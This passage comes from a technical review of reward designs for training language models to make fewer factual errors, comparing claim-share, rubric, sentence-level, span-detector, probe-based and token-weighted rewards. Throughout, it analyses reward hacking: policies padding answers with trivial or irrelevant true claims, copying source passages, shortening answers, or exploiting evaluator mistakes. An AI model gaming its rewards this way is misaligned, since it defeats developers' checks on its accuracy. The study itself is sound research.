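In the study, the KL penalty prevented this. When Chen, Asai and colleagues set the penalty's strength, β, to 0.001, the policy wrote very short, uninformative answers, and its AlpacaEval win rate fell. At 0.003, the answers kept their detail. The paper doesn't name the model used for this test. The main runs used 0.001 for Qwen3-8B and 0.003 for Qwen3-4B, so the right strength probably depends on the model. Adding a binary factuality reward to a recipe without a KL penalty could make answers much shorter.

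The researchers also tracked ten general benchmarks and planned to stop a run if any score dropped by more than 10%. They ended the claim-share runs after 1,000 steps to limit the damage, while runs with other rewards typically lasted 2,000.

Two later studies had less success with binary rewards. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, gave a reward of 1 only if an answer had no unsupported or contradicted sentence, so statements missing from the evidence counted as errors. On Qwen3-4B, the share of fully supported answers rose from 21% to 41%. But the average score for covering what the questions asked for was 0.33 instead of 0.46, and the model's win rate in creative writing fell from 21% to 11%. In early runs with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, answers became much shorter within a few steps. The stricter rule may explain some of the difference from the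 earlier study, since avoiding contradictions is easier than making sure that evidence supports every sentence.

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, found little benefit from either reward. They used different training prompts and had GPT-5 check the claims. The binary reward raised Qwen3-8B's share of supported claims from 60.2% to 62.7%, while a claim-share reward with extra terms for detail and relevance raised it only to 60.3%. On Qwen3-4B, neither reward changed the share by more than half a point. Both rewards were baselines for the researchers' own method, so the researchers may have tuned them less. Even so, the first study's large gains may depend on its prompts, documents and settings.

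### How a claim share can rise without fewer errors

If an answer has T claims and F of them are supported, its claim share is F/T. Adding a claim with probability q of being supported changes the expected share to (F + q)/(T + 1), which is higher whenever q is greater than F/T. If 45% of a model's claims are supported, adding one with a 50% chance of being supported raises the expected score. Once 98% are supported, only claims more than 98% likely to be supported raise it. These tend to be common knowledge, such as that Brazil is in South America, so the reward favours trivial claims more as the model becomes more accurate.

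The policy can also raise its score by adding true claims that don't answer the question. In an early experiment for *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) asked a model who Leon Wildes was, and nearly every claim in its reply was true but almost none answered the question. The model said that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law.

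Their remedy was a reward with three parts:

F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ R

The first part is the claim share with 1 added to the denominator, which prevents division by zero. It also slightly favours longer answers, since an answer with one claim scores 0.5 if the claim is true, while an answer with fifty true claims and no false ones scores 0.98. The second part rewards the number of supported claims. The third part uses a language model to compare the answer with one from a reference model, and R is 1 if the new answer is better and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set the importance of detail and relevance.

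The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with several versions of this reward and averaged the results over six sets of questions. The win rate is against the original model, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Reward | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5 | 22.1 | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Claim share | 30.0 | 10.1 | 69.7% | 43.5% |
| Claim share and detail | 38.3 | 10.5 | 74.5% | 36.9% |
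| Claim share and relevance | 29.0 | 10.8 | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| All three, with little weight on detail | 32.8 | 12.8 | 67.1% | 51.8% |
| All three, with more weight on detail | 44.2 | 17.0 | 67.0% | 45.7% |

Adding the detail term to the claim share raised the share of supported claims by almost five points, but only because the answers contained more true statements. The number of unsupported claims also rose slightly. The researchers found that many of the extra true statements were general and had little to do with the question. The model's falling win rate reveals this problem, but its claim share alone would have suggested an improvement.

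The relevance term prevented most of this but lowered accuracy by about a point and a half, and the researchers chose the version with claim share and relevance as their main model. Chen, Asai and colleagues' claim-share reward has no such term, which may explain much of its poor AlpacaEval result. However, the relevance term is an overall comparison by a language model, so it can't show which important fact an answer left out. The study also had no human checks, because of their cost.

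### Rewards for what an answer should contain

Even a perfect fact check has no reason to prefer a correct year to no year at all. Suppose a checklist of 20 facts about Teixeira includes the year of his citizenship, and the biography gets the other 19 right. The possible scores are:

| Score | Year wrong | Year left out | Year right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-contradiction verdict | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Claim share | 0.98 | 1 | 1 |
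| Share of checklist facts stated correctly | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Share correct among checklist facts attempted | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |

The third score is higher when a biography gives the right year, but it doesn't distinguish a wrong year from an omitted one. The fourth is lower when the year is wrong, but it doesn't distinguish the right year from an omitted one. Together, the two scores rank the three biographies correctly.

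Wang and colleagues made such a checklist, which they call a rubric, for each question. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each listed the points a good answer needs and some optional ones, and a third model merged the lists. An answer that covers all the required points gets a coverage score of 0.8. Optional points can add up to 0.2, but only once all the required points are covered. Trivia is less likely to earn credit this way, because a true statement that isn't on the list adds nothing to the score.

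Rewarding coverage alone had a predictable cost. Qwen3-4B's answers grew from 16 factual sentences to 36, and the share of answers with no unsupported sentence fell from 21% to 10%. The researchers got their best balance with

0.5 G + 0.4 C + 0.1 R

where G is the binary fact check, C the coverage score and R a relevance comparison like the one above. With this reward, 27% of answers were fully supported, average coverage rose from 0.46 to 0.50, and the creative-writing win rate rose from 21% to 29%. On the DeepSeek model, 38% of answers were fully supported, up from 21%, and coverage rose from 0.36 to 0.46.

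The fact check is less effective under this formula because an answer's first unsupported sentence lowers the reward by 0.5, but later ones don't lower it further. If a rubric has ten required points, covering one more raises the reward by 0.032. Once the policy has made one mistake, it therefore maximizes its reward by attempting every remaining point, even those it is unsure of. Nearly four out of five of the untrained Qwen3-4B's answers already contained an unsupported sentence. For biographies written from memory, almost no answers passed the fact check under any of the rewards. Replacing G with a claim share would penalize each additional error again, but it would also bring back the incentive to add trivial truths.

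A rubric can also require facts the policy hasn't learned. Rewarding those could make the policy less accurate, as training towards unfamiliar facts did in the DPO experiments of Lin and colleagues and of Gu and colleagues.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by building the checklist from the model's own knowledge. Before training, the base model answers each question eight times. A verifier checks every claim against Wikipedia, and the supported claims become the checklist once duplicates and unimportant details are removed. The policy then earns rewards for both checklist scores in the table above. To keep the policy from freely inventing facts that aren't on the list, a separate model estimates the truth of each claim in the answer without looking anything up. This model was trained on claims that Wikipedia supported or refuted.

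On four sets of long-form questions, this combination gave a better balance of accuracy and coverage than rewards based on FActScore, which made answers more accurate but less complete. Its checklist can include only facts that the base model stated at least once in eight attempts. If the model always wrongly writes that Teixeira became a citizen in 2023, the checklist will omit the correct year, and only the model that estimates truth from memory can penalise the error.

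## Sentence and span labels in the reward model

A reward model can keep labels separate and reward or penalise each sentence where it ends, instead of averaging the labels into one score for the whole answer. Fine-Grained RLHF (Wu et al., 2023) was the founding experiment for this approach. Its policy was T5-large, a model with under a billion parameters, which answered questions in a few sentences using passages supplied with each question. Its numerical results are therefore out of date, but the design and its weaknesses still matter.

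### Three kinds of error

The policy first imitated 1,000 human-written answers. Crowdworkers then marked errors in its answers to about 2,850 other training questions, and the researchers trained a separate reward model for each kind of error:

| Error | Unit | Reward model's output | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Part of a sentence | +1 or −1 | 0.3 |
| Incorrect or unverifiable facts | Sentence | +1 or −1 | 0.5 |
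| Missing information | Whole answer | A score learned from comparisons | 0.3 |

The factuality model takes the question, the passages and the answer as input, with a separator token before each sentence. At each separator, it outputs −1 if it predicts a factual error in the next sentence and +1 otherwise. Workers did not check the facts in text they had already marked as irrelevant, so the researchers excluded sentences marked only for irrelevance from the factuality model's training data. Otherwise, these unchecked sentences would have been labelled as true.

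PPO needs a reward for every token. If T is the position of a segment's last token, the reward for token t is

r_t = Σ_k Σ_j 1[t = T_j^k] · w_k R_k(x, y, j) − β log( π(a_t|s_t) / π_ref(a_t|s_t) )

Here k runs over the three reward models, j runs over the segments that model k scores, and w_k is that model's weight. The indicator 1[…] equals one at the end of a segment and zero elsewhere. The last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, where a_t is the token and s_t is everything before it.

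Suppose the factuality model labels all ten sentences of Teixeira's biography correctly. Nine sentences each receive 0.5 × (+1) = +0.5 at their last token, and sentence six, which has the wrong year, receives −0.5. The factuality rewards total 4.0, compared with 5.0 if the year were right. The −0.5 is at the full stop of sentence six, not at "2023", and PPO's value model then affects how much of it each token receives.

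These rewards are summed over sentences, so the total depends on length. A flawless biography of seven sentences earns 3.5, less than the ten-sentence one with an error. If a new sentence has probability q of passing the check, it adds 0.5 × (2q − 1) to the expected factuality reward, which is positive whenever q is above one half. A single verdict on the whole answer discourages adding sentences, because each one could introduce an error.

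### Results

The researchers compared this method with ordinary RLHF, using preferences from the same crowdworkers. They measured the share of sentences in new answers that the factuality model predicted to be free of errors:

| Training | Sentences predicted error-free |
|---|---|
| Imitation of 1,000 answers | 0.749 |
| Imitation of all 3,853 human-written answers | 0.756 |
| 1,000 answers, then preferences | 0.781 |
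| 1,000 answers, then fine-grained rewards | 0.816 |

Preferences alone produced about half of the improvement from 0.749 to 0.816. The score comes from the same model that supplied the reward, so the policy could have raised it by exploiting that model's mistakes. A human evaluation partly addresses this concern. Workers who marked errors in answers to 200 test questions found far fewer factual errors after preference training than before it, and fewer still after fine-grained training.

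Workers judged the fine-grained model's answer better overall for 61 questions (30.5%) and worse for 49 (24.5%), with ties in the remaining 45%. A fair coin tossed 110 times would give a split at least that uneven about 29% of the time, so this result is weak evidence that the model's answers are better overall.

In another test, the researchers removed the factuality model and kept the other two. The predicted error-free share on the development set was 0.640, compared with 0.825 with all three models and 0.735 before reinforcement learning. Without the factuality reward, the policy answered questions directly, used the passages less and fabricated more. The factuality model is necessary in this system, partly because the relevance model pushes the policy towards errors. But the test removes all information about facts, so it can't show whether attaching that information to individual sentences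 helped.

Changing the relevance weight alone moved the predicted error-free share on the test set by more than the 0.035 that separates the two kinds of training. Raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.4 lowered the share to 0.760, below the result for preference training. Lowering it to 0.2 raised the share to 0.860 and made the answers longer, with more material from the passages.

### Was it the location that helped?

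Fine-grained training differed from preference training in two main ways. Its reward marked which sentence was wrong, and it scored facts separately from relevance and completeness. A test of the effect of location alone would compare rewarding each sentence by its factuality label with adding up the same labels and giving the total as a reward at the end of the answer. Wu and colleagues did not run that comparison for facts, but they ran a close equivalent for toxic language.

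In that experiment GPT-2 continued prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, and an automatic scorer supplied the reward. One version gave the policy 1 minus the toxicity of the whole text. The other rewarded each sentence by how much it lowered the running toxicity score:

R_j = toxicity(y₁ … y_{j−1}) − toxicity(y₁ … y_j)

When these rewards are added up, every intermediate score cancels, so the total differs from the whole-text reward only by a constant. The two versions therefore measure the same thing but give the reward at different times. The worst toxicity score among four samples averaged 0.192 before training, 0.130 with the reward at the end, and 0.081 with sentence rewards. The researchers tuned some settings separately for each version, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. It is still the paper's best evidence that location information helps, though rudeness is much easier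 to recognise than a factual error such as a wrong year.

The factuality model labelled 77.8% of sentences correctly and the preference model picked the preferred answer in 57.2% of pairs, but these figures are not directly comparable. Chance is 50% for the pairs, while a model that always predicted "no error" would be right for about 68% of the sentences if errors were as common as in the training data. The preference model also had to predict an overall judgement, which may have had nothing to do with facts. It is fairer to compare the preference model with the completeness model, which also judged pairs and reached 70.9%, although the researchers derived its labels automatically from workers' corrections.

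The factuality model's F1 score was 67.5%. If 32% of sentences contained errors, as in the training data, these figures imply that the model flagged about 72% of the sentences with errors and about 20% of the correct ones. The average reward would then be −0.22 for a sentence with an error and +0.30 for a correct one, a gap about half as large as a perfect labeller would produce. Each label would carry 0.19 bits of information about whether the sentence contains an error, out of a possible 0.90.

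The reward model's mistakes often involved sentences that rephrased the passages instead of copying them, so a policy could raise its reward by copying.

A later method, FactAlign (2024), also trains on sentence labels, but without a reward model in the training loop. It extends KTO's good-or-bad labels from whole answers to single sentences. Amatya and colleagues tested it on a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of claims that are supported with the number of supported claims. The published FactAlign model scored 2.68 points above its starting model. When they retrained it without general-purpose data, it scored 2.64 points below its starting model, whereas the original paper had reported a gain of 24.8. The original method had also lost its gain without that data, so the sentence labels weren't enough by themselves to produce the improvement.

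### Training a detector to find the wrong words

A sentence label can't show that Teixeira's citizenship is true but its date is wrong, so a reward model needs to find the wrong words. In *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models to reason step by step about an answer and then list the passages its source doesn't support. Their method, RL4HS, uses reinforcement learning to train the detector itself.

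The reward is the overlap between the characters that the detector marked (P) and those that people marked (G):

precision = |P ∩ G| / |P|, recall = |P ∩ G| / |G|, F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the annotator marked "2023" and the detector marked "in November 2023". The detector's 16 characters include all 4 that the annotator marked, so recall is 1, precision is 0.25 and F1 is 0.4. If the annotator had marked "November 2023" and the detector only "2023", F1 would be 0.47. In both cases the detector found the error, and most of the lost score comes from disagreement about where the error begins.

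Error-free answers cause a different problem under GRPO, which is that they trained the detector to mark too little. Marking nothing in these answers earns the full reward of 1, whereas even a good attempt on an answer with errors usually earns only part of it. Reducing the reward for error-free answers doesn't help, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation restores the original scale. Su and colleagues instead halved the advantages for these answers after that division. For the 7-billion-parameter model, average recall rose from 47.3% to 51.2% and precision fell from 64.9% to 62.9%.

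They tested the detectors on RAGTruth, a collection of summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of structured data in which people marked unsupported text. These are averages over the three tasks:

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted | 30.0% | 71.2% | 42.2% |
| o3, prompted | 43.2% | 63.0% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, prompted | 39.7% | 25.4% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, imitating the human labels | 57.4% | 53.8% | 55.4% |
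| Qwen2.5-14B, RL4HS | 61.3% | 56.1% | 58.3% |

GPT-5 and o3 date from 2025, and newer models may do better. The labelled examples accounted for most of the trained detector's improvement over its untrained version, and reinforcement learning added about three points. If a developer used the detector to penalise text, about 39% of the characters it penalised would be ones annotators had left unmarked, and it would miss 44% of the characters they had marked.

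A 7-billion-parameter version trained on two of the tasks and tested on the third performed about as well as GPT-5, though not as well as the version trained on all three. This tests generalisation only weakly, because the three tasks share a dataset and annotation rules.

### New datasets

Huang and Lane (2026), in *SHAM-Bench*, ran a harder test. They combined nine human-annotated test sets covering six tasks and measured F1 on words instead of characters. The table compares a Llama-2 detector trained on RAGTruth with GPT-5-mini, which received only instructions and reasoned before answering:

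| Test set | Trained on RAGTruth | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth questions | 0.865 | 0.603 |
| RAGTruth summaries | 0.835 | 0.541 |
| FaithBench summaries | 0.323 | 0.387 |
| Summaries from older models | 0.357 | 0.514 |
| FAVABench open questions | 0.327 | 0.260 |
| Biographies | 0.354 | 0.525 |

The trained detector's score falls by more than half outside its own dataset, partly because of how the score is calculated. Huang and Lane averaged F1 over answers, and an answer with no labelled errors scores 1 if the detector marks nothing in it. About 82% of the RAGTruth question answers have no labelled errors, so a detector that never marked anything would score about 0.82. Su and colleagues pooled all characters before calculating F1, which gives no credit for error-free answers, and every detector they tested scored below 0.6 on the same questions. The trained detector was therefore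 less accurate on its own dataset than its score of 0.865 suggests.

Detectors still do worse on other datasets, and Huang and Lane trace this to how often errors occurred in the training data. The detector trained on RAGTruth, where most summaries contain few errors, marked too little text as wrong elsewhere. Another detector, PsiloQA, was trained on examples of which 96% contained errors. It marked too much text as wrong and scored 0.072 on RAGTruth questions. A policy that improves during training makes errors less often, so a reward model that uses a detector tuned to the policy's early answers may penalise more and more true text.

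Marking sentences is easier than marking words. GPT-5-mini averaged 0.498 across the six tasks for words and 0.691 for sentences. It marked at least part of 74.9% of the spans that people had marked, and when it marked too much, it included 23 extra words on average. *Mycelium* (2026), a survey of detection methods, also finds that different annotation boundaries can change span scores substantially, and proposes an additional measure based on whether one span contains the other.

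The human labels contain mistakes as well. Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 examine the 2,524 spans that GPT-5-mini missed completely, and it classified 64% of them as labelling errors. Most of the rest were subtle departures from the source, such as an overgeneralisation or an unsupported detail. No person checked the classifications, but if they are right, and the spans that GPT-5-mini did find were all real errors, it found at least part of about 89% of the real errors.

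### Reading the model's activations

The detectors above take text as input, usually alongside a source. A probe is a small classifier that instead takes a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes each token. It is trained to predict something from them, such as whether the current token belongs to a false statement. It can run while the model generates text and needs no search.

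*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) trains probes to flag invented names, dates and citations. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web and labelled the entities in long answers, counting those without enough evidence as hallucinated. An entity often spans several tokens, only one of which is wrong. In "born in 2002", for example, the error may be only in the last two digits. The training loss is therefore computed on every token at first, then shifts gradually to the highest-scoring token in each entity.

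For Llama-3.3-70B, the best probe had an AUC of 0.90, meaning a random hallucinated entity scored higher than a random supported one 90% of the time. The probe caught 72% of hallucinated entities at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of supported ones. At that threshold, if 10 of every 100 entities were hallucinated, the probe would flag about 7 of them and 9 of the 90 supported ones, so fewer than half of its flags would be correct.

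The probes transferred well in several tests:

- On medical questions that were not in the training data, the AUC was 0.91 and the probe caught 71% of hallucinated entities at the same false-alarm rate.
- On mathematics problems, where it judged whole solutions, the AUC was 0.87.
- When a probe built on one model judged another model's answers, its AUC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the result on its own model's answers.
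- Probes trained only on short trivia answers did worse on long answers, with an AUC about 0.10 below that of probes trained on long ones.

Errors in the automatic labels limit both the training and these scores. When Obeso and colleagues planted errors in Wikipedia text, their labelling method found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. The probes are also poorly suited to detecting false relations between real things. For example, if a biography credits Teixeira with another fighter's victory, it contains no invented name or date to flag.

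Finding where an error starts is the hardest part. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, trained probes to distinguish the first token of a hallucinated span from the later ones. F1 for the first token ranged from 0.11 to 0.35 across three small models and different types of probe, so a penalty aimed at the first token of a wrong year would often miss it. F1 for the later tokens reached 0.80 on TinyLlama, but those tokens made up 57% of the test text, and marking every token would have scored 0.73.

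Gupta and Buscaldi also had a second model read the first model's answer, and trained the probe on the second model's activations. This detected the first wrong token at least as well as using the activations of the model that wrote the answer, sometimes even when the second model was smaller. Using a second model could help detect confident errors, since it may not make the same mistake, but they did not test those errors separately.

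### Probes as rewards

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes to train Gemma-3-12B with reinforcement learning. One probe finds each checkable claim in an answer, and another estimates the probability that it is false. If that probability is high enough, the model must write a response that maintains, retracts or corrects the claim. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and the reward is based on these scores. The reward therefore applies to how the model handles a flagged claim, and not directly to the sentence in which it first made the claim.

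The probes score the policy's text from the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes that text, so the policy can't raise its reward by changing its own activations. It could still learn to write text that the probes score too highly. The researchers found no sign of this, but say longer training might change the result.

Their headline result is 58% fewer hallucinations, but most of that comes from intervening while the model writes. The total has three parts:

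| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The policy makes fewer false claims in its ordinary answers | 10 |
| Corrections placed in the answer make the rest of it more careful | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions resolve the flagged claims | 13 |

Only the first part remains if the developer turns the probes off. Even the untrained model achieved a reduction of roughly 31% when the probes monitored it and it inserted its own corrections. The trained policy made almost as many checkable claims per answer as the original model (63.4 versus 63.6), so the 10% improvement did not come from saying less.

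In these tests, 85% of the claims that the monitoring probes flagged were false, and the probes caught 56% of all false claims. The policy corrected 22% of the false claims that the probes caught and properly retracted 36%, but handled the other 42% badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, labelled the probes' training data and also judged the final results, so any systematic mistakes it made would affect both. Prasad and colleagues also audited the labels by hand.

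The probes' main advantage is cost. Scoring the first 300 training steps with them cost about $3,800, while the researchers estimate that Gemini with search would have cost about $344,000. The probes were also more accurate than Gemma's own written scores. When each was used to choose the best of 256 attempts to handle a flagged claim, the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often, so Gemma's activations contained information about its errors that its written scores did not.

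## Placing the penalty on the false words

A detector or probe can find the wrong year in Teixeira's biography, but the policy benefits only if the training update uses that location. Many training programs discard the location by averaging the labels into one score per answer.

The pilot study in *BALTO* shows how poorly this suits factual errors. Qwen3-8B answered each question in FinLLM-Eval, a financial test, eight times, with the relevant documents in its prompt. The study counted a statement as an error if the documents contradicted it or did not support it. On average, 2.77% of an answer's tokens were wrong, and the median was 1.87%. Yet 94.7% of the sets of eight answers contained at least one answer with an error.

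A 400-token answer with the average share of errors has 11 wrong tokens. If it fails a whole-answer check, GRPO lowers the probability of all 400 tokens with the same weight. Over many answers, the penalties on true statements partly cancel, but most of any single update still applies to text unrelated to the error.

### Giving each token its own weight

BALTO samples answers as GRPO does but replaces the shared advantage. An evaluator model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, reads each answer alongside the documents and works through three steps:

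1. It extracts the checkable claims, such as those with names, numbers, dates or relations.
2. It compares each claim with the documents and labels it supported or unsupported.
3. For each unsupported claim, it quotes the shortest stretch of text that makes the claim wrong. In "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024", this could be just "11.4%".

A program then matches the quoted text to the answer's tokens. If the evaluator can't isolate the wrong part, the whole claim counts as wrong. Each wrong token gets an advantage of −1. If an answer has N⁻ wrong tokens and N⁺ tokens in supported claims, each supported token gets N⁻/N⁺. Everything else gets zero, including the correct remainder of a false claim. For an answer with 2 wrong tokens and 40 supported ones, the weights are:

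| Tokens | Number | Weight of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| In supported claims | 40 | +0.05 | +2 |
| All others | Any | 0 | 0 |

With 80 supported tokens, each would get +0.025, so padding an answer with safe facts does not raise the total. Answers without errors get zero on every token for the same reason. Asking the evaluator to quote the wrong words adds about 3% to the checking time and an estimated 1% to the length of each training step.

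The model has a separate probability distribution at each position, so *BALTO*'s description of this balance as moving probability from false content to supported content isn't literally accurate. At each position, the model gives every candidate token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. If "2023" has probability p, a weight of −1 pushes its logit down in proportion to 1 − p and pushes every other candidate's logit up in proportion to that candidate's own probability.

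If the model is 99% sure of the wrong year, the push is initially only a hundredth of its maximum, so confident errors fade slowly at first. The probability that the wrong year loses goes mainly to the next most likely year. That year is probably correct when the right one is in the prompt, but a model writing from memory may switch to another wrong year. It would then do better to leave the date out, but BALTO gives no weight to the earlier words that commit the sentence to a date. Its developers designed it for answers based on supplied documents and say that its use without them is less explored.

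They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that BALTO's updates are less noisy than GRPO's if the answer's length in tokens is more than four times the average squared number of wrong tokens. An answer with two wrong tokens meets this condition if it is longer than 16 tokens. At the pilot's average error rate, however, answers longer than about 326 tokens fail it. In training on RAGTruth, the average size of BALTO's gradient was 0.020, compared with 0.145 to 0.214 for whole-answer rewards. This is only weak evidence of less noise, because smaller weights would produce smaller gradients anyway.

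### Other ways to use the location

*On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) presents RLFH, a method in which the policy checks its own answers. The policy splits each answer into statements, compares each statement with Wikipedia passages, and rates its importance from 1 to 5. PPO then trains the policy using a reward placed at the last token of each statement. The reward is positive for correct statements and negative for false or unverifiable ones, and its size increases with the statement's importance. A separate reward for informative sentences discourages very short answers.

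They also ran the comparison that Wu and colleagues had not run for facts. One version added up all the feedback and gave it at the end of the answer, while others gave it at the end of each sentence or statement. The table shows the average FActScore on two sets of questions and one of biographies:

| Where the reward falls | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 63.8% | 63.9% |
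| End of the answer | 65.1% | 64.7% |
| End of each sentence | 65.5% | 66.9% |
| End of each statement | 66.8% | 68.6% |

For both models, the score rises slightly each time the reward moves closer to the error. Some of Qwen's gain came from writing less. With statement-level rewards, it answered 59% of the biography prompts instead of 73%, and the number of correct claims in its biographies fell from 20.9 to 17.5. False claims fell further, from 23.1 to 15.5. In Llama's biographies, correct claims fell only from 17.6 to 17.3, while false claims fell from 12.5 to 11.0.

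Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a policy judging itself could learn to approve its own mistakes. In their tests, self-judging did at least as well on average as a fixed judge. The choice of judge also affected how much the policy wrote. When a fixed copy of Qwen2.5-7B judged Llama's answers, Llama's biographies shrank to an average of 6.8 correct claims.

*The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) introduces FSPO, which adjusts GRPO's advantage for each sentence of the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. A verifier labels each sentence +1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it, and 0 otherwise. The reward is the average of these labels, plus 1 if the final answer is right. GRPO gives the whole response one advantage, A. FSPO changes the sign of A where it disagrees with a sentence's label, so supported sentences get +|A|, contradicted ones get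 −|A|, and neutral ones keep A.

In the first section's example of four biographies of Teixeira, the flawed one had an advantage of −1.73 and the others +0.58. With FSPO, the sentence with the wrong year still gets −1.73, but the nine true sentences around it now get +1.73, three times as much as the same sentences get in a flawless biography. The size of the correction therefore still depends on how the whole answer compares with the others. If all the answers earn the same reward, the advantage is zero, and changing its sign has no effect. This case is an exception to Li and Ng's statement that the gradient is always non-zero when the evidence supports or contradicts a sentence.

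FSPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA from 38.2% to 58.4%. The training included 2,000 factual questions and about 8,000 mathematics problems, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the sign changes. In other tests, a version with the same reward but no sign changes did worse.

Sentences can mix true and false claims, and verifiers make mistakes. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *FARCA*, try to deal with both problems. Their method traces each claim to the tokens that express it and estimates how far to trust the verdict on it. The verifier's score for a claim becomes a number r from −1 (contradicted) to 1 (supported). The program then deletes the evidence sentence most similar to the claim and runs the verifier again. If r hardly changes, the verdict probably didn't depend on the evidence. The size of the change, Δ, determines a reliability weight w, which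 sets the advantage for the claim's tokens:

w = σ((Δ − 0.16) / 0.2)

advantage = (1 − w) A + w · r · |A|

Suppose a good answer has A = 1 but contains a claim with r = −0.9. If deleting the key sentence changes r by 0.56, then w is 0.88 and the claim's tokens get −0.67. If the deletion changes nothing, w is 0.31 and the tokens get +0.41, so the update still reinforces the claim, but less than the rest of the answer.

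In a pilot with human-checked verdicts, three verifiers were more accurate when Δ was larger. But the method probably works less well when a model invents a detail that no document mentions. Deleting one sentence should barely affect the verdict in that case, so FARCA would treat a correct detection of the invention as unreliable.

On Qwen2.5-3B, the average score on four hallucination tests was 17.9 before training, 20.0 with FSPO and 25.4 with FARCA. Ordinary GRPO, which rewarded only the format and the final answer, reached 23.2. FSPO also scored lower than ordinary GRPO on Llama-3.2-3B, so adding sentence labels can make training worse. FARCA's score fell by about one point when it spread each claim's signal over the claim's sentence, and by about the same amount when it gave every verdict full weight.

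FARCA's lead over GRPO may have other causes too. It scored 63.2% on a mathematics test, against 53.2% for GRPO, although both methods use the same training rule for mathematics problems. Versions of FARCA with one component removed still scored at least 61.0%. Learning from better factual signals might have improved the model's general reasoning, but the runs may also have differed in some other way.

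These methods need a judge that can connect a verdict to particular words. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) uses the policy's own predictions to find those words. It runs a finished answer through the policy twice, with and without the information the verifier used, and measures how much the prediction changes at each token. It then puts most of the penalty on the tokens with the largest changes. In one example, a database query selects the wrong column, and the method concentrates the penalty there instead of spreading it over the whole query.

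### BALTO against whole-answer rewards

BALTO trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B separately for three tests. FinLLM-Eval and RAGTruth require answers that agree with supplied documents. ConFiQA supplies documents that conflict with what the model learned in training, and counts an answer as right if it follows them. A ConFiQA score therefore measures faithfulness to the documents, even where they are false.

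The developers combine two measures into what they call a Q-Score. The first is the share of answers with no unsupported claim. The second, informativeness, is the share of answers with at least as many claims as the untrained model's answer to the same question. The combined score is their product. Each cell below gives the share of error-free answers, followed by the combined score, both in per cent:

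| Model and test | Untrained | Binary reward | Claim share | FSPO | BALTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, ConFiQA | 68.2 / 68.2 | 92.8 / 86.8 | 94.5 / 90.0 | 94.8 / 92.2 | 97.5 / 93.8 |
| 8B, RAGTruth | 40.4 / 40.4 | 89.8 / 49.9 | 92.0 / 67.9 | 73.1 / 62.1 | 98.4 / 70.0 |
| 8B, FinLLM-Eval | 34.6 / 34.6 | 90.2 / 35.3 | 91.7 / 46.9 | 59.4 / 48.7 | 92.5 / 53.6 |
| 4B, ConFiQA | 80.3 / 80.3 | 97.8 / 94.2 | 88.0 / 81.7 | 95.8 / 94.4 | 99.0 / 95.2 |
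| 4B, RAGTruth | 62.2 / 62.2 | 89.8 / 19.1 | 93.1 / 47.4 | 87.3 / 50.0 | 94.0 / 53.3 |
| 4B, FinLLM-Eval | 57.1 / 57.1 | 82.0 / 19.1 | 78.2 / 34.1 | 77.4 / 33.2 | 88.7 / 37.3 |

BALTO had the most error-free answers in all six cases and the best combined score of any trained model. But on two of the three tests with Qwen3-4B (RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval), the untrained model had a higher combined score than BALTO.

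Part of this comes from how the score is built. The untrained model automatically gets 100% for informativeness because the test compares its answers with themselves. If a second answer to each question were sampled from the same model, it would have at least as many claims as the first only somewhat more than half the time. The claim count also includes false claims, so an answer that drops one false claim and keeps every true one counts as uninformative. The combined score therefore can't show whether the 4B model lost useful content or mostly errors.

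The evaluator that labels BALTO's training data also produces both parts of this score, so a policy that learned to exploit the evaluator's mistakes would look better than it is. In a human check of 90 samples, the evaluator caught 92.4% of the unsupported claims, and 81.3% of the claims it flagged were unsupported. Within the false claims it correctly identified, 94.6% of the tokens it marked were wrong, and it marked 89.8% of the wrong tokens. By the same evaluator's count, the trained 8B model made fewer errors than Claude Opus 4.8 on ConFiQA and RAGTruth, but Opus had not been trained against that evaluator.

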